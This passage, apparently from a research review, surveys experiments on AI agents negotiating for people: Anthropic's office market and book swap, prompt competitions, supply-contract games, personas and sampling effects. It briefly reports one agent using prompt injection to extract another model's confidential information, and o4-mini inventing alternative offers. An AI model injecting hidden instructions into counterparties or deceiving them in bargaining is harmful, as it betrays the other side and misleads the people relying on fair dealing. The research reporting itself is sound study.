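Simple averages exaggerate the effect of the buyer's model because they ignore which items changed hands. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect estimated item by item, so much of it probably comes from differences in the goods sold. Anthropic adds that even the item-by-item estimates could be too high, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

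### What the aggressive instruction did

Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues, while others wanted one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for an aggressive agent. Those sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average.

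Anthropic therefore looked at how much of the available range each seller's agent captured:

share captured = (sale price − minimum price) / (asking price − minimum price)

Suppose a relaxed seller asks for $20, would accept $10 and gets $15. An aggressive seller asks for $50, would accept $30 and gets $40. The aggressive seller's price is $25 higher, but both sellers got a price halfway between their minimum and their asking price, so the aggressive seller did not bargain any better. After adjusting for each seller's range, the $6 advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

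The adjustment isolates what the agent did with the numbers it received. Aggressive people may still gain, because a high asking price is itself part of the instruction. If naming a higher figure brings in more money, they benefit from it even when an adjective such as "aggressive" adds nothing. The $6 doesn't establish that higher asking prices bring in more money, since people who ask for more may own better things.

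The absence of a significant effect is also weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The last column shows approximate 95% confidence intervals derived from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

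| Comparison | Estimated effect | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus seller, sale price | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Aggressive seller, sale price after the adjustment | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Opus buyer, price paid | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive buyer, price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus seller, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
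| Aggressive seller, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |

The model affected prices, but the data are too imprecise to tell whether an aggressive instruction had an effect of similar size. The instruction could have saved buyers as much as $3.30 per purchase, which is more than Opus saved them, or cost them more than $3.30. Its estimated effect on the chance of a sale is almost as large as that of Opus, but much less certain.

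The design explains the difference in precision. The same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another, so Anthropic could compare the two models on the same goods. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so comparing aggressive and friendly sellers always means comparing different people with different belongings. Anthropic also didn't assign aggression at random, and people who ask for it may differ in other ways that affect prices.

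### What people with the weaker agent noticed

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Among the participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Participants rated their satisfaction with individual deals only 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could also be due to chance.

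Fairness ratings were practically identical, averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. A rating of 1 meant unfair to one party, 4 meant fair, and 7 meant unfair to the other party. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an average near 4 is weaker evidence that individual deals were fair. Haiku agents sold too low and bought too high, so their mistakes would have pulled the average in opposite directions and cancelled out.

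In *Who governs the swarm?*, a blog post that discusses these results, the physicist Andrea Baronchelli (2026) argues that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. That describes an ordinary market well, but the participants in this experiment did see the alternatives, and 11 of the 28 still preferred what the weaker agent had done. One likely reason is that they were ranking whole collections of purchases and sales. At five or six trades per person, the price disadvantage comes to roughly $14 per market, which getting one item a person really wants can outweigh. With only 28 people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

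A principal's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on an agent's performance. In normal use the principal sees only one outcome, so a loss of a few dollars per deal is even harder to detect than it was here. A principal could detect the loss by running the same negotiation with another model, as Anthropic did, or by comparing prices over many similar deals.

凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a *Financial Times* report, gives the views of Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiation between AI agents. She thinks capable models could bargain expertly for people who have no time to learn how and cannot afford to hire a negotiator. But if the people with the most resources use the strongest agents, she thinks the technology could widen the existing gap in bargaining power.

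### Book swaps with changed instructions

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude about their reading for roughly five minutes. Their agents then traded on an open floor to find each of them a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could score how well an agent knew its principal. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as the participants did, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents still got 39% of pairs wrong. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded.

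A bargaining instruction can achieve less when the agent is wrong about what its user wants. Suppose a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography, but the agent has the preference reversed. A tougher agent is more likely to get the biography, which is the worse result for the reader.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Unlike in the office market, the instructions changed while the people and the books stayed the same. The model still affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

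The instructions still had some effect. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better for their principals. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could get a book.

Whether that concession was a failure depends on whose result counts. Suppose agent A's principal likes book P slightly more than book Q, while agent B's principal would be happy with P and has no use for Q. If A insists on P, B's principal gets nothing. If A takes Q, its principal gets a slightly less preferred book and B's principal gets P. A measure of A's own success includes only its principal's small loss. The cooperative agents may therefore have scored lower even if they followed their instructions perfectly, because they were instructed to do something that an individual score does not reward.

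### Prompts written to win

Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition between prompts, with 182,812 negotiations between language-model agents that 286 people had instructed. The scenarios included employment contracts and leases, which two sides normally negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a review of the field by Liang and Xu (2026), reports these figures and lists the competition among the evidence that a prompt's strategy is a central driver of results.

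The competition tested instructions under conditions that favoured finding an effect. The entrants wanted to win, so they had reason to put more into a prompt than a few words about style. If each entrant submitted one prompt, each prompt took part in nearly 1,300 negotiations on average, enough to reveal small advantages. By contrast, an agent in the office market made five or six deals per run.

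Some prompts also worked in ways that had little to do with toughness. 凤凰网 describes a negotiation in which one agent tried to make the other disclose confidential information through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions for the other model inside an ordinary message. If this works, the agent gains whether it bargains politely or firmly, because the opposing model follows the hidden instructions.

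Alex Imas and colleagues (2025) found that agents' results depended on who wrote the prompt, even when the model stayed the same. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the results reproduced and even amplified differences between the people the agents represented. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding on aggressive instructions is somewhat in tension with this work.

### A supply contract and the price of delay

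Liang and Xu varied both the models and the contents of the prompt in 9,840 two-party negotiations. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a contract, which set a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, at three levels of capability. Their prompts contained the payoff formulas, the probabilities and the cost of delay, but no advice on what to offer.

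The researchers compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is its best response to the other's, given what it believes, and each side updates its beliefs by the laws of probability as offers arrive. This gives a standard for how quickly two fully rational parties would agree and on what terms.

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If each extra round reduces the value of a deal, the delay loses between 21% and 34% of the maximum surplus, depending on how patient the parties are assumed to be. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since the discount factors are not estimates of the actual loss from waiting. Two programs that exchange offers within seconds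 may lose almost nothing by taking three rounds.

Capability mattered most for the size of the surplus. The most capable models captured 98.9% of it before delay, and the least capable 91.0%. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the top group. An agreement rate of almost 100% can therefore include many deals that one side should have refused.

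Delay narrows the top models' lead, because they took 3.25 rounds on average and the least capable took 2.75. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a rough calculation from these averages gives

98.9 × 0.9^2.25 ≈ 78 and 91.0 × 0.9^1.75 ≈ 76

so a lead of eight percentage points falls to about two. With a factor below about 0.85, the weaker models would come out ahead. A principal who needs a quick deal may gain little from a stronger model unless it also learns to settle sooner.

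How the two sides divided the surplus depended mostly on the patience figures announced in the prompts. Liang and Xu used a Shapley decomposition, which credits each factor with the explanatory power it adds, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. The patience figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. Capability, the type of buyer and who proposed first together accounted for the other 10%.

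Bargaining theory predicts that patience should matter this much. In Rubinstein's two-player model, if the proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the responder δ₂, the proposer's share is

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

A proposer gets 53% when both discount factors are 0.9. Its share rises to 71% if the responder's factor drops to 0.8, and falls to 36% if its own factor drops to 0.8 instead. The supply-chain game is more complicated because the buyer has private information, but being able to wait helps in the same way.

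In these experiments, both agents knew the patience figures. A real principal can write any figure into its own agent's prompt, even if it doesn't match what the principal loses from delay, and Liang and Xu show that a good choice raises the principal's payoff. The best setting varied with the role and the model. A chosen figure would help in real bargaining only if the counterpart believed that the agent was prepared to wait, either because it was told so or because it saw the agent refuse offers.

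The model also affected the split, but its capability did not reliably predict its share. When both sides used the same model, buyers received 70% of the surplus on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's models. When top models from different companies bargained with each other, Qwen's kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, the weakest result of any, although it is highly capable. The stronger of two OpenAI models did have an advantage, as replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. Anthropic's comparison of Opus and Haiku also covers only one company's models, so it does not show that a more capable model from one company will outbargain a weaker one from another.

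The prompt's effect can also depend on the model. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and no conversation, GPT-5-mini's split moved towards the buyer, from 41.9% to 51.3%. The same restriction moved Google's middle and top models towards the seller. A principal who tests a prompt on one model therefore cannot assume that it will help on another.

### Why the results conflict

The importance of any factor in an experiment depends on how widely the researchers varied it. Suppose a change of model moves a buyer's share 5 points above or below the average, and a change of instruction does the same. If the two act independently, each explains half of the variance. The instruction's share changes sharply if the experimenter chooses milder or stronger prompts:

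| Effect of the instruction | Effect of the model | Variance due to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| ±2.5 points | ±5 points | 20% |
| ±5 points | ±5 points | 50% |
| ±10 points | ±5 points | 80% |

The office market is probably close to the top row, because its instructions came from short interviews with colleagues, while its models, Opus and Haiku, were the strongest and the smallest that Anthropic had available. The supply-chain study is closer to the bottom row, because its prompts changed a number that the rational split depends on. Weak variation in the instructions doesn't fully explain why the model mattered more. In the book swap, Anthropic deliberately varied the instructions and gave the tough agents strongly worded orders, but the model still had the larger effect. Telling an agent how to behave seems to have less effect than telling it what a deal or a delay is worth.

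A friendly market is another possible cause. Anthropic says it did not make the office market especially competitive, and the participants were coworkers with $100 of the company's money. But friendliness alone would not make aggression useless, because an agent that pushes harder should get better prices if most others concede easily.

The number of alternatives may matter more. In the office market, with 69 agents and hundreds of items, a seller who disliked a low offer could wait for another buyer, and a buyer could look for a similar item elsewhere. The two sides in the supply-chain game could deal only with each other. In the six-party game, the company had a veto and made the final proposal, so the others could not reach a deal without it. This would explain why aggression did much more damage there, but no experiment has yet varied the number of alternatives while keeping the instructions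 fixed. The office market and the supply-chain game also had no votes or coalitions, so neither shows whether a larger group would give in to an aggressive agent or make a deal without it.

Training could also weaken an aggressive instruction. If training makes models agreeable, as Albayaydh and Zhao suggest, agents with aggressive prompts would sound tough and then concede. Anthropic doubts that its agents were bad at following instructions, and cites one that negotiated throughout in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its principal had asked. That example shows that the agent could control its style, which is easier than controlling its concessions. In one exchange, it offered $55 for a bike listed at $75 and accepted $65 as soon as the seller suggested it.

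Tough and cooperative agents did get different results in the book swap, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation. The agents' offers would be better evidence. If training softens aggression, agents with aggressive prompts should open almost as generously as the others, or open lower and then concede faster. The large differences between companies' models in the supply-chain study fit the idea that training gives models lasting bargaining habits, but those models differ in too many ways to attribute the results to training for agreeableness.

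Finally, the studies measured different things. Suppose a buyer values an item at $30 and the seller would accept anything above $10. A friendly buying agent closes the deal 90% of the time, at a price of $20, and an aggressive one closes it 60% of the time, at $15.

| Measure | Friendly agent | Aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price in completed deals | $20 | $15 |
| Share of talks that end in a deal | 90% | 60% |
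| Buyer's average gain per negotiation | $9 | $9 |
| Seller's average gain per negotiation | $9 | $3 |
| Total surplus per negotiation | $18 | $12 |

Aggression would appear to save the buyer $5 in a study of prices, do serious harm in a study of agreement, and have no effect in a study of the buyer's average gain. The office-market result for aggressive buyers concerns prices in completed deals, while the main result in the six-party game concerns the rate of agreement. Both results could therefore be right even if the instruction had changed the agents' behaviour in the same way.

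## How agents given the same goal come to bargain differently

An agent told to get as much as it can must still decide how much to ask for, when to give way and which offers to refuse. Those decisions depend on the rest of its prompt, the underlying model and chance. Most experiments that isolate one of these influences have only two parties, so their results may not carry over to larger groups. The three-player chip game of Qian and colleagues is an exception.

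### Scores and roles

Agents usually differ from the start because each has its own score table and role. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of the role by having four small OpenAI models each negotiate a house sale with a copy of itself 100 times. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay at most $235,000, and the seller would take no less than $225,000. The study compared the models with people who had negotiated the same sale in an earlier study.

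They summarised each side's concessions by fitting a curve to its offers:

y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x. The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the curve describes a negotiator who starts near one price, moves, and settles near another. The total movement is 2|b|, its midpoint is d, and a and c set its speed and timing. About 58% of the movement falls within a window of 1.32/|a| turns, which Shah and colleagues use to define a rigidity index:

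CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

T is the number of turns in the negotiation. An index near 1 means the side held firm except for one short burst of concessions, and an index near 0 means it conceded throughout. Human sellers scored 0.72 in talks that averaged 5.6 turns, so their burst lasted about 1.6 turns (0.28 × 5.6).

| Negotiator | Rigidity as buyer | Rigidity as seller | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
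| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

Every model was more rigid as a seller than as a buyer, and the gap was much wider than it was for people. The sellers gained little from this rigidity, since a price of $225,000 gives the buyer the whole surplus. The rigidity index measures only the timing of concessions, so a seller that opens near its minimum and then refuses to move scores as rigid but still gets a poor price. Three of the four models often revealed the seller's minimum early. The index is imprecise, because a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any series of five or six offers.

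Shah and colleagues then rewrote the roles to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong seller had a house in high demand and no hurry to sell, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. Prices barely changed. When the prompt described the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price stayed between $233,800 and $235,000 across all six scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at $225,000.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore bargaining power, but the models may simply have followed the prices in their prompts and paid little attention to the circumstances described. A seller desperate for a sale still had a minimum of $225,000, and both strong and weak buyers had a target price of $225,000. Similarly, the agents in Anthropic's office market gained little from the word "aggressive" in their instructions.

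### Personas

A persona is a description of an agent's character added to its prompt. In an early experiment, Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave GPT-4-turbo agents ten personas, each high or low in one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The prompt named the trait and listed words and habits that go with it. Every persona played every other, and itself, in both seats, which separates the persona's effect from the seat's.

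In 1,000 two-party games, the agents had six rounds to divide $100 and got nothing if they failed. They reached a deal in 64.3% of the games. When a disagreeable agent struck a deal with an agreeable one, it took an average of $67 if it made the first offer and $59 if its opponent did. But two disagreeable agents never reached a deal, and with failed games counted as $0, the more accommodating agents earned more overall.

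In another 500 games, the agents divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent valued them at $1, $2 and $3 each, and the other at $3, $2 and $1. Splitting everything equally gives each side $30. If each takes all of its favourite item and they split the bananas equally, each gets $40. The agreement rate rose to 89.0%, and the disagreeable agents lost most of their advantage, because a good result now depended on finding such trades as well as on holding out.

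The descriptions in the prompts included phrases such as "slow to anger" and "stays in background", which are close to instructions about how to negotiate. Persona differences of this kind are therefore assigned by the prompt, even when it never mentions a bargaining strategy.

Later work gives experimenters finer control. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) sets each trait to one of six levels, which allows 6⁵ = 7,776 personas. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting warmth and dominance on scales from 0 to 100, so that researchers can test combinations that people find hard to sustain, such as very warm and very dominant. They warn that a step from 60 to 70 may change behaviour more or less than a step from 70 to 80, and that the effect may vary between models.

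Persona prompts can make personality matter more than it does among people. In simulated job negotiations, *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) reports deals for 95% of highly agreeable candidates and none of the disagreeable ones. In a dispute between a buyer and a seller, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) finds that a more agreeable persona lowered GPT-4's score in both roles, while no personality trait predicted people's scores. Simulations with personas are therefore doubtful evidence of how much personality affects human bargaining.

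### Three kinds of trader in one game

The three-player chip game of Qian and colleagues has no personas. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has its own private values for the other colours, drawn from between $0.10 and $1.00. Over nine turns, each player proposes three trades, offering chips of one colour for chips of another. If both other players accept, the program picks one of them at random.

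The 216 human participants played 144 games in versions with two, three and four colours, and they kept their gains from one game as a bonus. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and *Bayesian agents*, the statistical programs written for this game, then played from the same starting positions. The language models were instructed to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss.

The Bayesian agent tracks the probability of each value that the other players might place on their chips. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which depends on its own profit and the chance that someone accepts. Suppose it offers a green chip for a red one and both players refuse. If they accept any profitable trade, a red chip must be worth at least $0.50 to each of them. The refusals rule out 44% of the possible range, so the agent can make a better-informed proposal next.

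The table shows the share of the maximum surplus that each kind of group reached.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

GPT-4o and people did not differ significantly in any version. The Bayesian agents beat people clearly with three and four colours, but their lead with two colours could be chance. The players' proposals in the three-colour game differed much more than these totals:

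| Players | Proposer's average gain from accepted trades | Gain the proposer sought in refused trades | Chips given per chip received in accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |

The Bayesian agents asked for a lot, and the other players often refused. People mostly swapped similar numbers of chips, which looks fair to players who can count each other's chips but cannot see their values. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received and left much of the gain to its partner. GPT-4o and Gemini both sometimes proposed trades at a loss, against their instructions. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of about $0.30 per accepted proposal.

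GPT-4o's generous proposals did little harm to its groups because every player took turns proposing, so an agent that conceded on its own turn gained on the others' turns. A player that proposed like a Bayesian agent might do very well in such a group, but Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

Accepting quickly could also make an agent miss a better trade. In one game, a player gave up nine of its ten red chips for a gain of $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered a trade that would have been worth $2.00 to it, but the trade required ten red chips and it had only one left. Qian and colleagues call this *forced regret*, and GPT-4o agents often ran into it because they committed their chips early.

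Better prompting did little to change these habits. When GPT-4o was prompted to list several proposals and then choose one, its three-colour result rose only from 62% to 64%. Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, had a different habit. About 90% of their offers swapped one chip for one chip, and they created less surplus than GPT-4o.

The comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini best isolates the effect of the model, because both played from the same starting positions with the same prompts. Comparing the language models with people or with the Bayesian agent changes more than one thing, because people played for real money and the Bayesian agent had a strategy designed for the game.

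### Model profiles

The house sale shows that prices can differ more between models than between runs of the same model. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $3,500 above GPT-4.1-mini's, while the middle half of each model's prices spanned less than $2,000.

The models also relied on fewer tactics than people did. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the tactic in each turn, and human annotators helped group the labels into 12 categories. Opening with a strong figure and conceding gradually made up 50% of GPT-4.1-nano's tactics and 34% of GPT-4o-mini's, but only 18% of people's. People most often listened and asked about the other side's needs, which made up 30% of their tactics but less than 5% of every model's. The most deceptive model, o4-mini, invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, and people did in 3%.

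A model's profile also depends on the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios with strong and weak parties when the prompt left out the description of the house and recent local prices. With that information, it was between $230,000 and $233,800. Adding the information therefore changed the price by more than the gap between the two models in the basic sale.

Models from the same company can also bargain differently. When each model played against a copy of itself in Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, the buyer's average share of the surplus ranged from 53% to 91% across Qwen models, but only from 38% to 42% across OpenAI models.

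When a model bargains with a copy of itself, the result reflects both sides' habits. A generous buyer facing a timid seller may settle at the same price as a tough buyer facing a tough seller. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing 13 models against a programmed counterpart in the same 1,800 two-party negotiations. The program sets its prices by fixed rules, so differences in the results come from the model under test. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they captured different shares of the surplus.

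*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) describes how models failed in different ways in a multi-agent negotiation. Without extra support for tracking the state of the talks, GPT-5.2 kept repeating one action, while DeepSeek softened its position in 67% of runs. Neither model ever reached an agreement, so two models can have the same agreement rate for opposite reasons. A simple program that conceded as time ran out did reach agreements.

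### Openings and turn order

An opening offer becomes part of the history that every agent reads on later turns. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that final terms followed the opening figures more closely than they followed the values the parties placed on the issues. Turn order matters partly because it determines who names the first figure. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents bargaining over a camera reached a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

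In theory, the second player has the advantage in Noh and Chang's six-round game because they make the last offer. A purely rational opponent would accept $1 at that point rather than get nothing, so the second player could expect $99. But the GPT-4-turbo agents reached a deal in only 66 of the 130 fruit games that went to the final round, and in many pairings the first player earned slightly more.

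In larger groups, speaking first can affect some results but not others. The agents in *CalBench* (2026) arranged meetings while trying to keep their calendars private. First speakers lost more privacy than later speakers (4.71 compared with 3.78), but the resulting meetings were no worse for them. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where agents proposed laws and voted on them, the first proposal won 25% of the time among copies of one model and 12% in mixed groups. This may be because copies of a model find the same arguments persuasive, but the comparison is only suggestive, since a proposal's chance of winning also depends on how many others it competes with.

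### Random sampling

Two copies of a model can make different offers from identical prompts. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers measure the effect by repeating a negotiation and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the picks.

Averages over many negotiations are usually stable. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) repeated 160 buying and selling tasks with three seeds and found that results varied far less between seeds than between proprietary and open-weight models. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no systematic effect in that study, nor did changing it between 0.3 and 1 in *Diversity Without Fidelity*. Abdelnabi and colleagues saw GPT-4 reach agreement less often at a higher temperature, but the drop was fewer than three games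 in 20, so it may have been chance.

An agent's average success rate can stay stable across runs even when the results of individual cases change. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-E4B succeeded in 54%, 54% and 56% of cases with three seeds. The averages would look just as steady if each case were an independent draw with a 54% chance of success, but two runs would then give the same result in only about 50% of cases (0.54² + 0.46²). Actual runs probably agree more often, because some cases are easier than others. In a study of persuasion, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), two runs of the same set-up led to the same verdict in 117 of 148 conversations (79%). One negotiation in which an agent seems unusually tough is therefore weak evidence about the agent.

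### What each agent has seen

Chance differences can last once they enter an agent's history. Suppose two copies of a model begin with the same prompt, and one happens to open with a high demand that the other parties accept. Only that copy's next prompt will contain a successful high demand.

The experimenter decides how much of this history an agent sees. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies agents that try to agree on a shared name. Each agent's prompt lists its last two, five or ten encounters, with both sides' choices and whether they matched, so two copies that meet different partners soon have different prompts. In the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues, an agent's trust scores can also carry information from earlier negotiations.

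Offers vary with what the other side has just done. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that in talks that ended in agreement, agents raised their bids after 54% of dismissive messages and lowered them after 40%, compared with 71% and 23% in talks that broke down. These figures do not show that the message caused the change, because talks that were already going badly may have produced both the dismissals and the higher bids. An experimenter could test this by changing only the dismissive message in a saved history and sampling the next bid again.

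Identical learners can become specialists because their histories differ. In the market simulation of *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), agents began with equal weights on four market conditions, and those that won a few early rounds by luck put more weight on the conditions in which they had won. After 500 rounds, one agent's weight on rising markets had grown from 25% to 82%. The simulation did not involve bargaining, and its agents had a learning rule that reinforced success, whereas a language model with fixed parameters can use its history only as text.

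### A test for interaction differences

For an interaction difference, the agents must start with the same model, prompt and scores, and their strategies must then diverge by more than sampling noise. That noise can be surprisingly large. Suppose each of three identical agents makes a tough offer with a probability of 50% in each of 20 rounds, regardless of what has happened before. The share of tough offers per agent has a standard deviation of

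√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11 percentage points

and the toughest and softest of the three will differ by about 19 points on average. With ten agents, the average gap is about 34 points. A researcher who looked at one run could easily describe a "hardliner" and a "conciliator" in a group where every agent behaves the same way.

Suppose that agents tend to repeat themselves. Each begins as if it had already made one tough offer and one soft one, and the probability that its next offer is tough equals its share of tough offers so far. Three such agents will differ by about 52 points on average after 20 rounds. With more rounds, the gap between independent agents shrinks towards zero, while the gap between self-repeating agents stays near 50 points. Long runs therefore help distinguish lasting differences from noise.

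Language-model agents also allow a more direct test. If the model is fixed and keeps no memory between calls, any lasting difference between identical agents must come from the text of their histories. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Start several copies with the same prompt and scores, and assign seats and names at random.
2. Stop after a number of rounds and save each agent's full prompt.
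3. Sample the next offer many times from each saved prompt.
4. Check whether offers differ more between agents than between repeated samples from one agent.
5. Repeat the whole game many times, and check that the tough agents do not always have the same seat or name.

In games such as Qian and colleagues' chip game, players given identical score tables have nothing to gain from trading. The experimenter could instead rotate different tables so that every agent plays with each one equally often.

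*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar method outside bargaining. It repeatedly restarts a social world of 50 agents from the same point and tests saved copies of the agents along the way. Some pairs formed ties in several reruns, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Because these agents have different personas, a pairing that recurs in every rerun is probably due in part to how the designers described them. If the agents were identical, chance should give the roles to different agents each time.

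### Whether identical agents specialise

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) comes closest to testing how agents given the same goal come to bargain differently. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 20, the total rises by 200 and may overshoot, so the group does better if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

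Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions and tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates. Many groups of identical agents showed measurable differences, but Riedl attributes them to noise and short-lived drift. Stable differences appeared when each agent had a persona, and they grew stronger when the prompt also asked agents to think about what the others might do. The interaction seems to have amplified differences the designer had introduced. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target.

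In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) looked for social roles in group chats about planning a project. The behaviour profiles of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B had an average similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 for a group of different models. The differences among the copies could be sampling noise, because El Kandoussi compared them with mixed groups and not with the similarity that chance alone would produce. Behaviours such as leading and agreeing disappeared when agents worked alone, but this is weak evidence of emergent roles because a lone agent has nobody to lead or agree with.

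Copies of the same model can struggle to make different choices even when they need to. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games in which copies of a model chose at the same time, without messages, and each tried to maximise its own reward. Several open-weight models did very badly in two-player games that reward different choices, because both copies tended to pick the same option. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better, including in chicken, a game where each player wants to hold firm but both do worst if neither yields. The researchers did not test these two models in games with four or more agents.

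*Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this problem the *symmetry trap*. Identical agents had to choose different targets without communicating, and at temperature 0 they never completed a competitive task, even when one was publicly assigned the role of leader and the other follower. Sampling noise led them to choose different targets on some steps, but it also made them less reliable when they needed to choose the same one. Bargaining in turns avoids the complete version of the trap because one agent moves first and the other then sees a different prompt. But the resulting difference in behavior may come from the agents' seats, so the test has to assign seats at random.

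*OpenLife* (2026) reports that six autonomous agents became easier to tell apart over time. The agents used different tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a model, so they were probably not copies of one model. The researchers also changed the system several times during the run.

None of these experiments has identical agents bargain over a surplus, and the bargaining experiments do not meet the test either. The buyer and seller in the house sale have different prompts, the parties in the five-party game have different score tables, and Qian and colleagues compare kinds of player, not individual agents across repeated runs from the same starting position. There is good evidence that roles, personas and models change how agents bargain, but not yet good evidence that identical self-interested agents develop lasting strategies of their own.

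"Emergence" is therefore too strong a word for the differences between bargaining agents found so far. Researchers also use the word to mean that a group is more than the sum of its parts, which is different from specialisation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that anyone who makes this claim should test whether the group as a whole carries information that its members do not carry separately. Riedl pooled the groups, applied such a test and found a positive result in all three conditions. The result depends on the pooling, because only about 3.5% of individual groups passed one version of the test at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. Even a convincing result would show that the agents' guesses were linked over time, which can happen without any agent taking on a lasting role.

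## How agents use what they know about the others

An agent that knows what the other parties want should be able to get a better deal. It has to work out what they value, find trades in which it gives up little and gains a lot, and hold to those trades over several turns. An agent can work out what the others value and still gain nothing. Most of the evidence comes from two-party bargaining, apart from one six-party negotiation and an auction with six traders.

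### One trade in numbers

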